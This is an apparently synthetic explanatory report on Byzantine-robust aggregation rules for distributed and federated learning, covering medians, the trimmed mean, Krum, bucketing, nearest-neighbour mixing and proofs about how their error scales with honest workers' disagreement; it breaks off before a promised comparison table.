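# Robust aggregation rules that adapt to the agreement among honest workers

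## What is robust aggregation, and why does disagreement among honest workers help attackers?

Robust aggregation is a set of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong or hostile results. Many datasets are too large for a single machine, and others, such as patient records, must stay at the institution that holds them, so engineers split the work among machines called workers. Each worker computes on its own share of the data, and a central server combines the results. When the data stay private on phones or in hospitals, this arrangement is called federated learning.

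The usual way to combine workers' results is to average them, but one bad worker can push an average anywhere. Robust rules replace the average with something closer to a median, which limits the damage a bad worker can do but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining damage depends heavily on how closely the honest workers agree.

### The server, the workers and the plain average

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a long list of numbers x, to lower a loss, which measures the model's errors. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

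In distributed gradient descent a round begins when the server sends the current parameters xₜ to all n workers. Each worker i computes a gradient on its own data and returns it as a vector vᵢ. The server turns the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule F, and takes a step of size γ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

A Byzantine worker is one that may send the server anything. The name comes from the "Byzantine generals problem", which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed for distributed computing in 1982. Such workers are also called attackers for short, though they need not be malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes alongside deliberate sabotage. The standard model still assumes the worst case, in which only the server is trusted and the attackers can see every honest vector,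 know the rule and coordinate their messages.

Now suppose that F is the plain average, that worker n is an attacker, and that the attacker would like the result to be some vector U. It sends

vₙ = n·U − (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁)

and the honest vectors cancel, leaving an average of exactly U. An earlier version of the same work, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), contains this calculation for any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so trusting some workers more than others does not help. The server would have to give the attacker a weight of zero, and for that it would need to know who the attacker is. The problem is not confined to huge networks. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that a single corrupted hospital can displace a jointly trained clinical model arbitrarily far, and such collaborations often have only three to six members.

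### The honest average and the honest spread

Ideally, the server would compute the honest average, which is the mean of the vectors that the honest workers sent. It cannot do so directly because it does not know which workers are honest. Let n be the number of workers, f the number of attackers among them (the attacker number), and δ = f/n the attacker fraction. We assume throughout that δ is below one half, since an attacking majority could pass itself off as the honest side.

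The other quantity that matters is how far apart the honest vectors lie. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, measure it by pairs. For any two honest workers i and j,

E‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² ≤ ρ²

where E stands for the expected value and ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length. This report calls ρ² the honest spread.

Honest workers disagree because of noise and heterogeneity. Noise arises because a worker usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data in each round, so its vector vᵢ differs by a random amount from its true gradient ∇Lᵢ(x), where Lᵢ is the loss on all of worker i's data. The variance σ² bounds this error, so that E‖vᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(x)‖² ≤ σ². Heterogeneity arises because workers hold different kinds of data. A hospital that sees mostly elderly patients and one that sees mostly children would compute different gradients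 even if each used every record it had. The variance ζ² bounds the average of ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² over the honest workers, where L is the mean of their losses.

The difference between two honest workers' vectors is the difference between their noises plus the difference between their true gradients. If the noises are independent and average to zero, the cross terms vanish in expectation, and the expected squared distance between the vectors of two honest workers picked at random is at most 2σ² + 2ζ².

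Workers can reduce the noise in their gradients by using larger batches or by averaging gradients over several rounds. A batch ten times larger, for example, cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth. Neither method removes the differences between workers' data, such as those between the records of a children's hospital and a geriatric ward. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) explains that when all workers hold data from the same source, attackers can exploit only the gradient noise, and methods that reduce variance can prevent this. When the data differ, such methods help little.

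### Four standard rules

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For entry k it lines up the n values it received and takes the middle one:

[F(v₁, …, vₙ)]ₖ = median([v₁]ₖ, …, [vₙ]ₖ)

The trimmed mean also works entry by entry, but it throws away the most extreme values at both ends and averages the rest. How many it throws away depends on the assumed attacker number f̂, the number of attackers that the operator sets the rule to withstand, which may differ from the true f. With the values of entry k in rising order as a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, the result is

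[F(v₁, …, vₙ)]ₖ = (a_{f̂+1} + … + a_{n−f̂}) / (n − 2f̂)

The geometric median handles whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = the z that minimises ‖z − v₁‖ + … + ‖z − vₙ‖

The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the plain average. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) builds its method on the geometric median, which withstands arbitrary corruption of less than half the total weight.

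Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the vectors it received. An obvious first attempt would choose the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two colluding attackers defeat that: one sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole cloud away from the honest workers, and the other sends that displaced centre and wins. Krum therefore scores each vector only against its n − f̂ − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the one with the lowest score:

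F(v₁, …, vₙ) = the vᵢ that minimises Σ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f̂ − 2 vectors vⱼ nearest to vᵢ

So the trimmed mean and Krum need an attacker number as input, and the two medians do not. The requirement bites in small groups. Krum's guarantee needs n ≥ 2f̂ + 3, which means that four hospitals cannot use it against even one attacker, and Malkani notes that with four hospitals and f̂ = 1 the trimmed mean is just the median under another name. (Centred clipping, a later rule, takes a distance as its setting instead of a head count.)

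### What the spread lets an attacker do

Any of these rules can handle a wild value, but an attacker who sends plausible values is harder to deal with. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, warn that moderate values from a few machines are hard to detect and can still reduce performance considerably. The only apparent standard for what counts as "moderate" is how much the honest vectors differ from one another.

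In a simple example, a model has one parameter and ten workers, two of them attackers. The eight honest workers send 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14, which average 10. Both attackers want to push the result up, and both send 14. In a second case, the honest workers disagree a tenth as much, sending 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4, which also average 10. The attackers can again copy the largest honest value, now 10.4, or keep sending 14. The trimmed mean and Krum run with f̂ = 2, and with one parameter the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

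| Rule | Wide spread, attackers send 14 | Narrow spread, attackers send 10.4 | Narrow spread, attackers send 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.8 | 10.08 | 10.8 |
| Median | 11.5 | 10.15 | 10.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.17 | 10.12 | 10.12 |
| Krum | 12 | 10.2 | 9.9 or 10.1 (a tie) |

The attackers shift the median by 1.5 when the honest workers' values are widely spread, but by only 0.15 when the spread is narrow. Going back to 14 gains them nothing, because the median responds to the order of the values and not to their size. Krum does better still against the bold attack, since the two 14s are now far from all the other values. The plain average has the smallest error in the first column, where the false values are mild, but its error returns to 0.8 in the last column, however closely the honest workers agree. If the attackers had each sent a million, the average would have been near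 200,000.

A better rule could have done somewhat better in the wide case, but there is a limit. Suppose the workers who sent 6 and 7 are the attackers, and all three 14s are honest. The server receives the same ten numbers as before, but the honest average is now 11.875. The server can't rule this out from the numbers, and the eight values now assumed to be honest are even closer together than the original eight. A rule that uses only these numbers must give the same answer either way, so it will miss one of the two averages by at least 0.94. With the narrow spread and the attackers at 10.4, the same swap puts the two averages only 0.19 apart, and the unavoidable error falls to about 0.09.

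*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a worker whose update looks "weird". The update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or it may come from an honest worker with rare data and contain information that the others lack. Because the server cannot tell which, the spread among honest updates determines how much harm an attacker can do while passing as honest, and the smallest squared error that any rule can guarantee grows in proportion to ρ².

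The same paper isolates the effect in an experiment where 25 workers trained a classifier of handwritten digits. Five of them were attackers that only copied one honest worker's vector every round. No filter can catch this, since the copied vector is a real one. When all workers held similar data, the copying hardly mattered, and Krum reached 90% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median 91%. When the honest workers held different digits, Krum fell to 37% and the median to 64%, while the plain average stayed at 93%. Part of that loss would occur without attackers, because rules that favor the middle neglect unusual honest workers. In a separate test with no attackers, on data where some digits were much rarer than others, the median dropped from 98% to 80% once the workers' data differed.

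Malkani found the same effect in three real medical datasets, where the median-type rules gave the least influence to whichever institution sent the most atypical updates. In the heart-disease data this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the training records, but in the cancer datasets it tended to be the larger centres.

Noise in honest workers' gradients gives attackers another way to hide. A gradient computed from a random batch has a random error, and over many rounds these errors largely cancel. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks that hide a small push inside this noise and repeat it in the same direction every round. The pushes don't look suspicious in any single round, but they add up instead of canceling, and the model can end up far from where honest training would have taken it.

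At the other extreme, all n − f honest workers send exactly the same vector, so attackers can't disguise a different vector as honest disagreement. The shared vector has a majority, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) remark in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that any reasonable rule should return it.

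## What must a rule adapt to before it counts as agnostic?

An aggregation rule ought to become more accurate as the honest workers come to agree, since attackers then have less disagreement to hide in. In 2021 Karimireddy and colleagues expressed this as a bound on a rule's error. They later required the rule to meet the bound without receiving the honest spread ρ² as an input. A rule that does so is "agnostic", a term that refers to the spread and not to the number of attackers.

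### The error bound of 2021

Older work in robust statistics mostly studied a rule's breakdown point, the fraction of attackers at which its output can become arbitrarily large. A rule can have a high breakdown point and still return a poor estimate, so Karimireddy and colleagues wanted a standard that also covers accuracy.

Suppose that the server receives n vectors, at least (1 − δ)n of them from honest workers. The honest vectors are independent, their spread is ρ², and v̄ is the honest average. A rule F is a (δ_max, c)-robust aggregator if, for every δ up to δ_max and whatever the attackers send,

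E‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ²

Here δ_max is the largest attacker fraction the guarantee covers, and c is a constant that measures the rule's quality (smaller is better). The expectation is over the noise in the honest vectors and any random choices the rule makes.

Because the bound is a product, it falls to zero when either δ or ρ does. With δ = 0 there are no attackers, and the rule must return the plain average exactly. A median fails this requirement. If a large, odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, their average is close to 0, but the median is always +1 or −1.

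When ρ = 0, the rule must return the honest workers' shared vector exactly, whatever the attackers send. The median meets this requirement, but the plain average does not. A robust aggregator therefore has to act like an average when nobody attacks and like a majority vote when the honest workers agree completely. When both δ and ρ are positive, the rule may make some error.

### Two things the server may not know

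The 2021 definition does not specify whether a rule may use the value of ρ². Centred clipping, the rule presented with it, does use that value, because the proof computes the clipping radius from ρ. The same authors, Karimireddy and colleagues, gave a stricter definition in their paper on heterogeneous data, posted in 2020 and published in 2022. It keeps the bound cδρ² but requires it to hold at every value of ρ², for a rule that "does not need to know ρ² (only δ)".

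They treat the two quantities differently because ρ² changes during training, while δ stays the same. A hospital network might decide at the outset that at most two of its ten members could be compromised, and keep that limit throughout training. To supply ρ² as well, it would have to measure the disagreement among the honest members in every round, using a set of vectors that includes the attackers'.

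In *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two notions most clearly. They call a rule that meets the bound a robust aggregator, and an agnostic one if the server computes the result without knowing the spread. Their definition also assumes slightly less about honest workers, because it bounds the average squared distance over all honest pairs rather than the distance between each pair.

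The condition excludes some serious methods. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) notes that the most efficient rules with strong guarantees assume that the defender can somehow compute the variance of the honest vectors. The rule it proposes does not need this variance.

The trimmed mean counts as agnostic, but centred clipping, which takes only a distance as its setting, does not. Confusing the two unknowns would reverse this classification, because "agnostic" would then mean not needing to know the number of attackers.

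A rule may use δ, but *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) points out that δ in the 2022 definition is an upper bound on the attacker fraction. An operator who allows for 20% attackers therefore gets a guarantee of 0.2cρ², even if only 5% of the workers are hostile. Exact recovery in the absence of attackers likewise requires the operator to know there are none.

### Why no rule can beat the order δρ²

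A better rule could lower the constant c, but no rule can remove the factor δρ². The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues is similar to the attacker swap in the previous section, but it also includes the attacker fraction.

Suppose there are 100 workers, up to a quarter of them attackers, and ρ = 1. In the peaceful situation, everyone is honest, and each worker independently sends 2 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise. The expected squared distance between two workers is 0.875, which is within the limit of 1, and the true mean is 0.25. In the hostile situation, every honest worker sends 0, and the attackers send as many 2s as chance would have produced in the peaceful one. That usually takes about 12 or 13 attackers, and 25 are available. In both situations the server receives about a dozen 2s and the rest 0s, but it should output about 0.25 if the 2s are honest and 0 if they are not.

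For general δ and ρ, the rare value is ρ/√δ, and each worker sends it with probability δ/2. The mean is then ρ√δ/2, so the squared gap between the two right answers is

(ρ√δ/2)² = δρ²/4

On average, δn/2 workers send the rare value. By Markov's inequality, the chance that more than δn do is at most one half, so at least half the time there are enough attackers to reproduce exactly the values sent when there is no attack. A rule that answers halfway between 0 and the mean misses both by half the gap. *Learning from History* states a lower bound of exactly δρ², but a squared gap of δρ²/4 supports only a smaller constant, so the proof establishes the order of the bound but not the stated constant.

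An agnostic rule cannot return even the halfway point. In the hostile situation, the honest workers agree perfectly, so their spread is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. All of the error then occurs in the peaceful situation, where the honest workers merely sent a few large values.

More workers would not help, since the argument works equally well with 100 million of them. If half the workers are attackers, the error can be arbitrarily large, because each half can send a different vector and there is no way to tell from the vectors which half is honest. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) restates the lower bound and, like the 2021 paper, concludes that the definition is the tightest possible.

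The squared error is proportional to δ rather than δ² because ρ² limits only the *expected* squared distance. A few honest workers can therefore send vectors as long as ρ/√δ, which the server can't safely keep or discard. If every honest vector were certain to lie within a distance ρ of a known point, the server could shorten any vector that reached farther, and a fraction δ of attackers could move the average by only about δρ. The squared error would then be about δ²ρ², which with 1% attackers is a hundred times smaller than δρ².

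### A bound for every input

Allouah and colleagues replaced the expected value with a guarantee that holds for every set of vectors the server could receive. Let S be any group of n − f workers, and let v̄_S be the mean of their vectors. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors and all such groups,

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄_S‖², summed over the workers i in S

The sum divided by |S| is the variance of the group's vectors around their mean. The condition covers every group because any n − f workers might be the honest ones. The smallest κ that satisfies the condition is the rule's robustness coefficient.

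This version has a lower bound too, with a shorter proof. Suppose that ten workers, two of them attackers, send eight 0s and two 1s. If the eight 0s are honest, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest group might instead consist of the two 1s and six of the 0s. Its mean is 1/4 and its variance is 3/16, so the answer 0 has a squared error of 1/16, which is one third of the variance. Hence κ is at least 1/3. The same calculation for any n and f gives

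κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

With four attackers among ten workers, the bound is 2, and with five, no finite κ exists. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) applies the same 0-and-1 inputs to a rule configured for f̂ attackers when only f < f̂ are present, and gives a higher bound of f̂/(n − f − f̂).

Any (f, κ)-robust rule also satisfies the agnostic definition when there is at least one attacker. The link is an identity for the variance:

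(1/|S|) · Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄_S‖² = (1/(2|S|²)) · Σ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

where the sum on the right runs over all ordered pairs i, j in S. Each squared distance on the right has an expected value of at most ρ², so the expected variance is at most ρ²/2 and the expected squared error at most κρ²/2. Setting this equal to cδρ², with δ = f/n, gives

c = κn/(2f)

In the example with ten workers and two attackers, a rule that reached the lower bound κ = 1/3 would have c ≈ 0.83. A rule whose κ stays at 1 regardless of the number of attackers does much worse when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 workers, its c is 50 and the bound cδρ² is ρ²/2, the same as with 30 attackers. To keep c constant, κ has to shrink in proportion to f/n. Allouah and colleagues observe that the 2022 definition does not formally require a constant c, but without one, the factor δ does not guarantee that the bound shrinks as attackers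 become rarer.

The conversion does not work in reverse. If nine honest workers send 0 and a tenth sends 1, the largest squared distance between two of them is 1, but their variance is 0.09. Because ρ² must cover the largest distance, a bound in terms of ρ² can be looser than one in terms of the variance. Yi, You and colleagues (2023) accordingly call (f, κ)-robustness the stronger notion in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*. They compare it with the agnostic definition and two related ones, which differ in how they measure disagreement among honest workers. The table adds the 2021 definition.

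| Definition | Largest squared error allowed | Where the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregator | cδρ², and the rule may use ρ² | On average |
| Agnostic robust aggregator | cδρ², and the rule may not use ρ² | On average |
| (f, λ)-resilient averaging | λ² times the largest squared distance between two honest vectors | For every input |
| (f, κ)-robustness | κ times the variance of the honest vectors | For every input |
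| (f, ξ)-robust averaging | ξ times the variance in the direction where it is largest | For every input |

The last column matters in practice because a bound on the average squared error permits large errors in individual rounds. If the bound is 1, a rule can satisfy it by being exact in 99 rounds out of 100 and having a squared error of 100 in the other. Under (f, κ)-robustness, a large error is possible only in a round in which the honest vectors lie far apart. Allouah and colleagues make this objection to bucketing, a technique that averages randomly chosen groups of vectors before applying a rule. The random grouping lowers the variance of the honest vectors on average, but an unlucky grouping can still give the server a large error.

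The every-input definition does not contain ρ². Its right-hand side uses the honest vectors' actual variance in each round, and the same κ must work whether that variance is huge or tiny. A rule with a finite κ therefore adapts to the spread by definition, so calling it "agnostic" adds nothing.

Researchers still use both kinds of guarantee. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) builds on the (δ, c) definition. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses the every-input criterion, with ν in place of κ, and treats the output of any rule that meets it as a gradient with limited error.

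### Why a rule without a built-in length adapts

Many rules adapt for a simple reason, which is that they contain no fixed distance. Suppose that every worker's vector is a times as long as before, for some positive number a, and that the same vector b is then added to each. For the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum, the output changes in exactly the same way:

F(a·v₁ + b, …, a·vₙ + b) = a·F(v₁, …, vₙ) + b

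The median and the trimmed mean depend on the order of the values in each coordinate, and shifting all values or stretching them by a factor a preserves that order. Stretching multiplies all distances in the geometric median by a and all squared distances in Krum by a², so the same point still minimizes the sum.

Now suppose that someone has proved an error bound for such a rule at a single spread, say ρ = 1. For honest vectors with that spread, the expected squared error is at most cδ, whatever the attackers send. To extend the bound to any other positive ρ, divide all n vectors by ρ. The honest vectors now have spread 1. The attackers' vectors have changed as well, but the bound covers anything they might send, so

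E‖F(v₁/ρ, …, vₙ/ρ) − v̄/ρ‖² ≤ cδ

Because the rule scales with its inputs, F(v₁/ρ, …, vₙ/ρ) equals F(v₁, …, vₙ)/ρ. Multiplying both sides by ρ² then gives

E‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ cδρ²

which is the agnostic bound. The division by ρ takes place only in the proof. The server never performs it and never needs to learn ρ. Shifting helps in the same way with location: a bound proved for honest vectors centred on zero also holds when they are centred anywhere else.

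The case ρ = 0 needs a separate step because we cannot divide by zero. The honest vectors are then identical, so they satisfy every positive bound on their spread. The expected squared error is therefore smaller than any positive number, so it is zero.

The ten-worker example from the previous section shows the effect. Its narrow case, with the attackers at 10.4, is the wide case shrunk tenfold around 10, and every rule's error shrank tenfold with it, even that of the plain average. The average scales with its inputs just as the median does, but attackers can give it any error they like at spread 1, so there is no bound to carry over to other spreads. Adaptation by this route takes both the scaling property and a finite bound at one spread. (It is not the only route: a rule that used a fixed distance merely to choose between two adaptive rules would still meet the larger of their two bounds.)

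Scaling also explains why a rule can take the number of attackers as an input and still adapt. That number does not change when all the vectors become ten times longer. A clipping radius, by contrast, is a length, so a fixed radius becomes larger relative to the vectors as they shrink.

In its simplest form, centred clipping with a fixed radius τ pulls any vector farther than τ from a chosen centre back to distance τ, then averages the results. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, give a counterexample in which all honest workers send 0, the centre is 0, and the attackers send τ/2. No vector lies beyond the radius, so the rule returns the plain average, δτ/2. Repeating the procedure from this new centre gives the same answer. The honest vectors have no variance, yet the error is positive, so no finite κ can satisfy the every-input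 definition. The rule also violates the agnostic bound, which allows no error when ρ = 0.

With ten workers, two attackers and a radius of τ = 1, the attackers each send 0.5 and the rule returns 0.1. If all inputs become ten times larger, the attackers' values rise to 5, and the rule shortens them to 1 and returns 0.2. A rule that scaled with its inputs would return 1. The fixed radius therefore limits large hostile values but leaves small ones unchanged, however closely the honest workers agree. If the radius is small compared with the honest spread, the rule also shortens honest vectors.

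The radius in the 2021 proof avoids both problems because it is proportional to ρ, but the server must know ρ to compute it. This is why Karimireddy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that centred clipping "is not agnostic", and they left open the question of a version that sets its own radius.

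## Which aggregation rules adapt to the honest spread, and how do they do it?

Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median use no fixed distance, so their errors shrink as the honest workers come to agree. But they don't meet the agnostic bound cδρ², which also requires the squared error to fall in proportion to the attacker fraction δ. The trimmed mean meets both requirements, and the other rules can too if the server first averages some of the vectors together, by bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing. The guarantees below assume that the operator knows the number of attackers f and sets f̂ = f.

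### Why medians and Krum fall short

In the previous section's ±1 example, the honest average was close to 0 but the median was +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that Krum and the geometric median fail in the same way. These rules return a value close to a typical worker's, but no honest worker in this example has a value close to the average.

A single attacker can exploit this, as Allouah and colleagues show. Suppose that of 101 workers, 50 honest ones send −1, 50 honest ones send +1, and the attacker sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The median is +1 because 51 of the 101 values are +1. Krum also returns +1, because each +1 has more exact copies than any −1. The squared error of both rules equals the honest variance, so their κ is at least 1. The lower bound f/(n − 2f) that applies to every rule is only 1/99 here. The median and Krum would still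 return +1 with a million evenly split honest workers and one attacker.

The error can't grow without limit, however. For the geometric median, the proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let z be the geometric median, v̄ the honest average, and r the average distance of the honest vectors from v̄. For each honest worker i and each attacker j,

‖z − vᵢ‖ ≥ ‖z − v̄‖ − ‖vᵢ − v̄‖

‖z − vⱼ‖ ≥ ‖vⱼ − v̄‖ − ‖z − v̄‖

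Add these up over the n − f honest workers and the f attackers, and write A for the attackers' total distance from v̄. The total distance from z to all the vectors is then at least

(n − 2f)·‖z − v̄‖ − (n − f)·r + A

But z is the point with the smallest total distance, so that total cannot exceed the total distance from v̄, which is (n − f)·r + A. The term A cancels, which is why attackers gain nothing by sending remote vectors, and what remains is

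‖z − v̄‖ ≤ 2 · (n − f)/(n − 2f) · r

With two attackers among 20 workers, the geometric median therefore lies within 2.25r of the honest average. If the honest workers halve their distances from v̄, this limit halves too, so the rule adapts to the spread. It hardly adapts to the number of attackers. As f falls, the factor approaches 2, and the ±1 example shows that no better proof could bring it down to zero. As the previous section explained, such a constant does the most harm when attackers are rare.

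### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues fix these rules with bucketing. The server randomly splits the n vectors into groups of s and averages each group. It then passes the n/s averages to a base rule such as Krum or a median.

Averaging s randomly chosen honest vectors divides their variance by s, so the expected squared distance between the averages of two groups without attackers is at most ρ²/s. However, a single attacker can corrupt its whole group's average. If every attacker lands in a different group, attackers control f of the n/s averages, and the attacker fraction rises from δ to sδ.

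With 40 workers, δ = 0.1 (four attackers) and s = 4, the server has ten averages. The spread among the honest averages has fallen to ρ²/4, but the attackers may control four of the ten, or 40%. The four attackers land in four different groups in 59% of shuffles, and on average they spoil 3.55 groups. In the ±1 example, with 18 honest workers on each side, about 40% of the attacker-free groups average exactly 0, and only about 10% remain at +1 or −1. Groups of five would be too large, because four attackers could then control half of the eight averages, which no median can withstand.

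This gives the rule for choosing s. If the base rule tolerates attacker fractions up to δ_max, the largest safe group size is

s = ⌊δ_max/δ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Ignoring the rounding, the spread among honest averages becomes ρ²/s = δρ²/δ_max. The base rule's squared error is at most a constant times this, so it is now proportional to δρ². Rarer attackers allow larger groups, and larger groups bring the averages closer together. When there are no attackers at all, the server can put everyone in one group and return the plain average.

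Neither the shuffling nor the averaging involves a length, so the combination still adapts to ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues prove the following guarantees, where d is the number of model parameters.

| Base rule after bucketing | Attacker fraction tolerated | Order of the expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Below 1/4 | δρ² |
| Geometric median | Below 1/2 | δρ² |
| Coordinate-wise median | Below 1/2 | dδρ² |

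Krum's lower limit comes from the way Karimireddy and colleagues prove their bound, not from the rule itself. Krum uses the data to choose which of its inputs to return, so a bound on the expected error of a vector chosen in advance does not cover the one it picks. Karimireddy and colleagues say the original analysis of Krum overlooked this. Allowing for the worst of m averages would fix the problem but multiply the bound by m. Their proof avoids that factor, but it works only when attackers control less than a quarter of Krum's inputs, which limits s to 2 in the example with 40 workers. Allouah and colleagues later proved a bound for Krum that holds for any attacking minority.

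The factor d would be the more serious problem, since modern models have millions of parameters or more, but it is an artefact of the proof, as Karimireddy and colleagues suspected. The proof bounds the error in each coordinate by the spread of the whole vector, then adds up d such bounds. The variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its coordinates, so if the median's squared error in each coordinate is at most κ times that coordinate's variance, its total squared error is at most κ times the total variance, with no factor of d. Allouah and colleagues use this argument to remove d from the bounds for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

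The constants matter more in practice than the table suggests. For the geometric median, let ν be the gap between δ_max and one half. Karimireddy and colleagues give the constant as c = 1/(ν(½ − ν)), but the preceding lines of their proof lead to 1/(ν²(½ − ν)). Both expressions grow without limit as δ_max approaches one half, so the largest safe group need not be the best one.

The inequality for the geometric median makes this concrete. Applied to m = n/s averages, f of them hostile, it bounds the expected squared error by

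4 · ((m − f)/(m − 2f))² · ρ²/(2s)

| Workers and attackers | Group size s | Bound on the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 workers, 4 attackers | 1 (no bucketing) | 2.5ρ² |
| | 2 | 1.8ρ² |
| | 4 | 4.5ρ² |
| 400 workers, 4 attackers | 1 (no bucketing) | 2.0ρ² |
| | 20 | 0.18ρ² |
| | 40 | 0.45ρ² |

With 10% attackers, groups of two improve the bound slightly, but groups of four make it worse than it is without bucketing. With 1% attackers, groups of 20 improve the bound more than tenfold. The group size s should therefore grow as attackers become rarer, but stay well below its upper limit. Karimireddy and colleagues reached a similar view from their experiments, where groups of two were usually enough.

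### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replace the random groups with groups of nearby vectors. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each vector vᵢ with yᵢ, the average of the n − f vectors closest to vᵢ, including vᵢ itself. It then passes all n mixed vectors to the base rule. The attackers still control at most f of the n inputs, so their share does not rise as it does with bucketing.

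In the ±1 example with 20 workers, suppose two are attackers. Nine honest workers send −1, while the other nine and both attackers send +1. The 18 vectors nearest to a +1 are the eleven +1s and seven of the −1s, which average 0.22. Those nearest to a −1 are the nine −1s and nine of the +1s, which average 0. After mixing, the server has eleven copies of 0.22 and nine of 0. The median and Krum both return 0.22, and their squared error drops from 1 to about 0.05.

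In general, the neighbourhood of an honest vector vᵢ and the honest group each have n − f members, so they differ in at most f members. Any attacker's vector in the neighbourhood has displaced an honest one by being at least as close to vᵢ, which limits how far away it can be. Allouah and colleagues deduce that ‖yᵢ − v̄‖² is at most 4f/(n − f) times the mean squared distance from vᵢ to the honest vectors. Averaged over all honest workers, that mean is twice the honest variance. The average squared distance from the honest mixed vectors to v̄ is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) times the variance.

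This limit covers both the spread that remains among the mixed vectors and any shift in their centre. If the base rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For any base rule with a constant κ, mixing therefore reduces κ to order f/n, which is the best possible order. As with bucketing, the proven bounds improve only when attackers are fairly rare. For the geometric median with two attackers among 200 workers, mixing lowers the bound on κ from 4.1 to 0.41. With two among 20, the bound rises from 5.1 to 5.4, although the ±1 example shows that mixing can help a great deal in that case too.

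The main argument for mixing over bucketing is that mixing is deterministic, so it avoids the risk of an unlucky random grouping. Allouah and colleagues show that for any given shuffle, there are inputs that bucketing does not help at all, namely those where every group contains identical vectors. For example, suppose eight honest workers send four +1s and four −1s, and the server pairs them at random. Of the 105 possible pairings, 24 reduce the variance from 1 to 0 because every pair averages to 0, 72 halve it, and nine leave it unchanged because each pair consists of equal values.

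An unlucky shuffle may also scatter the attackers over as many groups as possible. Allouah and colleagues argue that such rounds give the attackers their best opportunity to do damage. This is true of single rounds, but the server can prevent attackers from causing a bad shuffle by drawing the shuffle after all the vectors have arrived. The expected error already includes these rounds. How much they matter depends on whether training can recover from an occasional bad step.

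### The trimmed mean and one-mean clustering

The trimmed mean reaches the order f/n without preliminary averaging. It trims a fixed number of values rather than all values beyond a fixed distance, so the range of the remaining values narrows as the honest values draw closer together.

Its guarantee depends on a simple fact about sorted lists. Suppose that q of the attackers' values survive in some coordinate. Then at most f − q attackers' values are among the f that the rule discarded at the top, so at least q of the discarded values there are honest, and the same holds at the bottom. Each surviving hostile value can therefore be matched with an honest value above it and another below it. It is no farther from the honest average than the more distant of the two. Since the values that the rule keeps and the honest values differ in at most 3f places, Allouah and colleagues obtain

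κ ≤ 6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

In the ±1 example with 20 workers, the trimmed mean discards the two lowest and two highest values, averages the remaining seven −1s and nine +1s, and returns 0.125.

Relying on the count is also the rule's weakness, because the operator has to supply it and a wrong value causes further problems. The geometric median doesn't need the count, but has the drawback of a constant κ. Bucketing needs δ to set the group size and mixing needs f to set the neighbourhood, so a median combined with either one loses the advantage of not needing the count.

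Yi and colleagues object that the trimmed mean discards 2f values in every coordinate, losing information from honest workers. Their alternative, one-mean clustering with outliers, aims to average the tightest cluster of n − f vectors. Finding that cluster exactly is NP-hard, so they consider only the received vectors as possible centres. For each one, the server sums the squared distances to its n − f nearest vectors, itself included. It then picks the centre with the smallest sum and returns the average of those n − f vectors. Yi and colleagues prove that this sum is at most twice the optimum.

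This rule is almost identical to Krum. The version of Krum that Allouah and colleagues analyse scores the vectors in the same way but returns the winning vector itself. Returning the average of that vector's neighbourhood instead lowers κ from a constant to order f/n, with the same bound as for the trimmed mean. In the ±1 example, this changes the answer from 1 to 0.22.

### How the coefficients compare

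The table gives the formulas for κ that Allouah et al. and Yi et al. derived, first without numerical constants and then with them. The figures are for 20 workers and two attackers.

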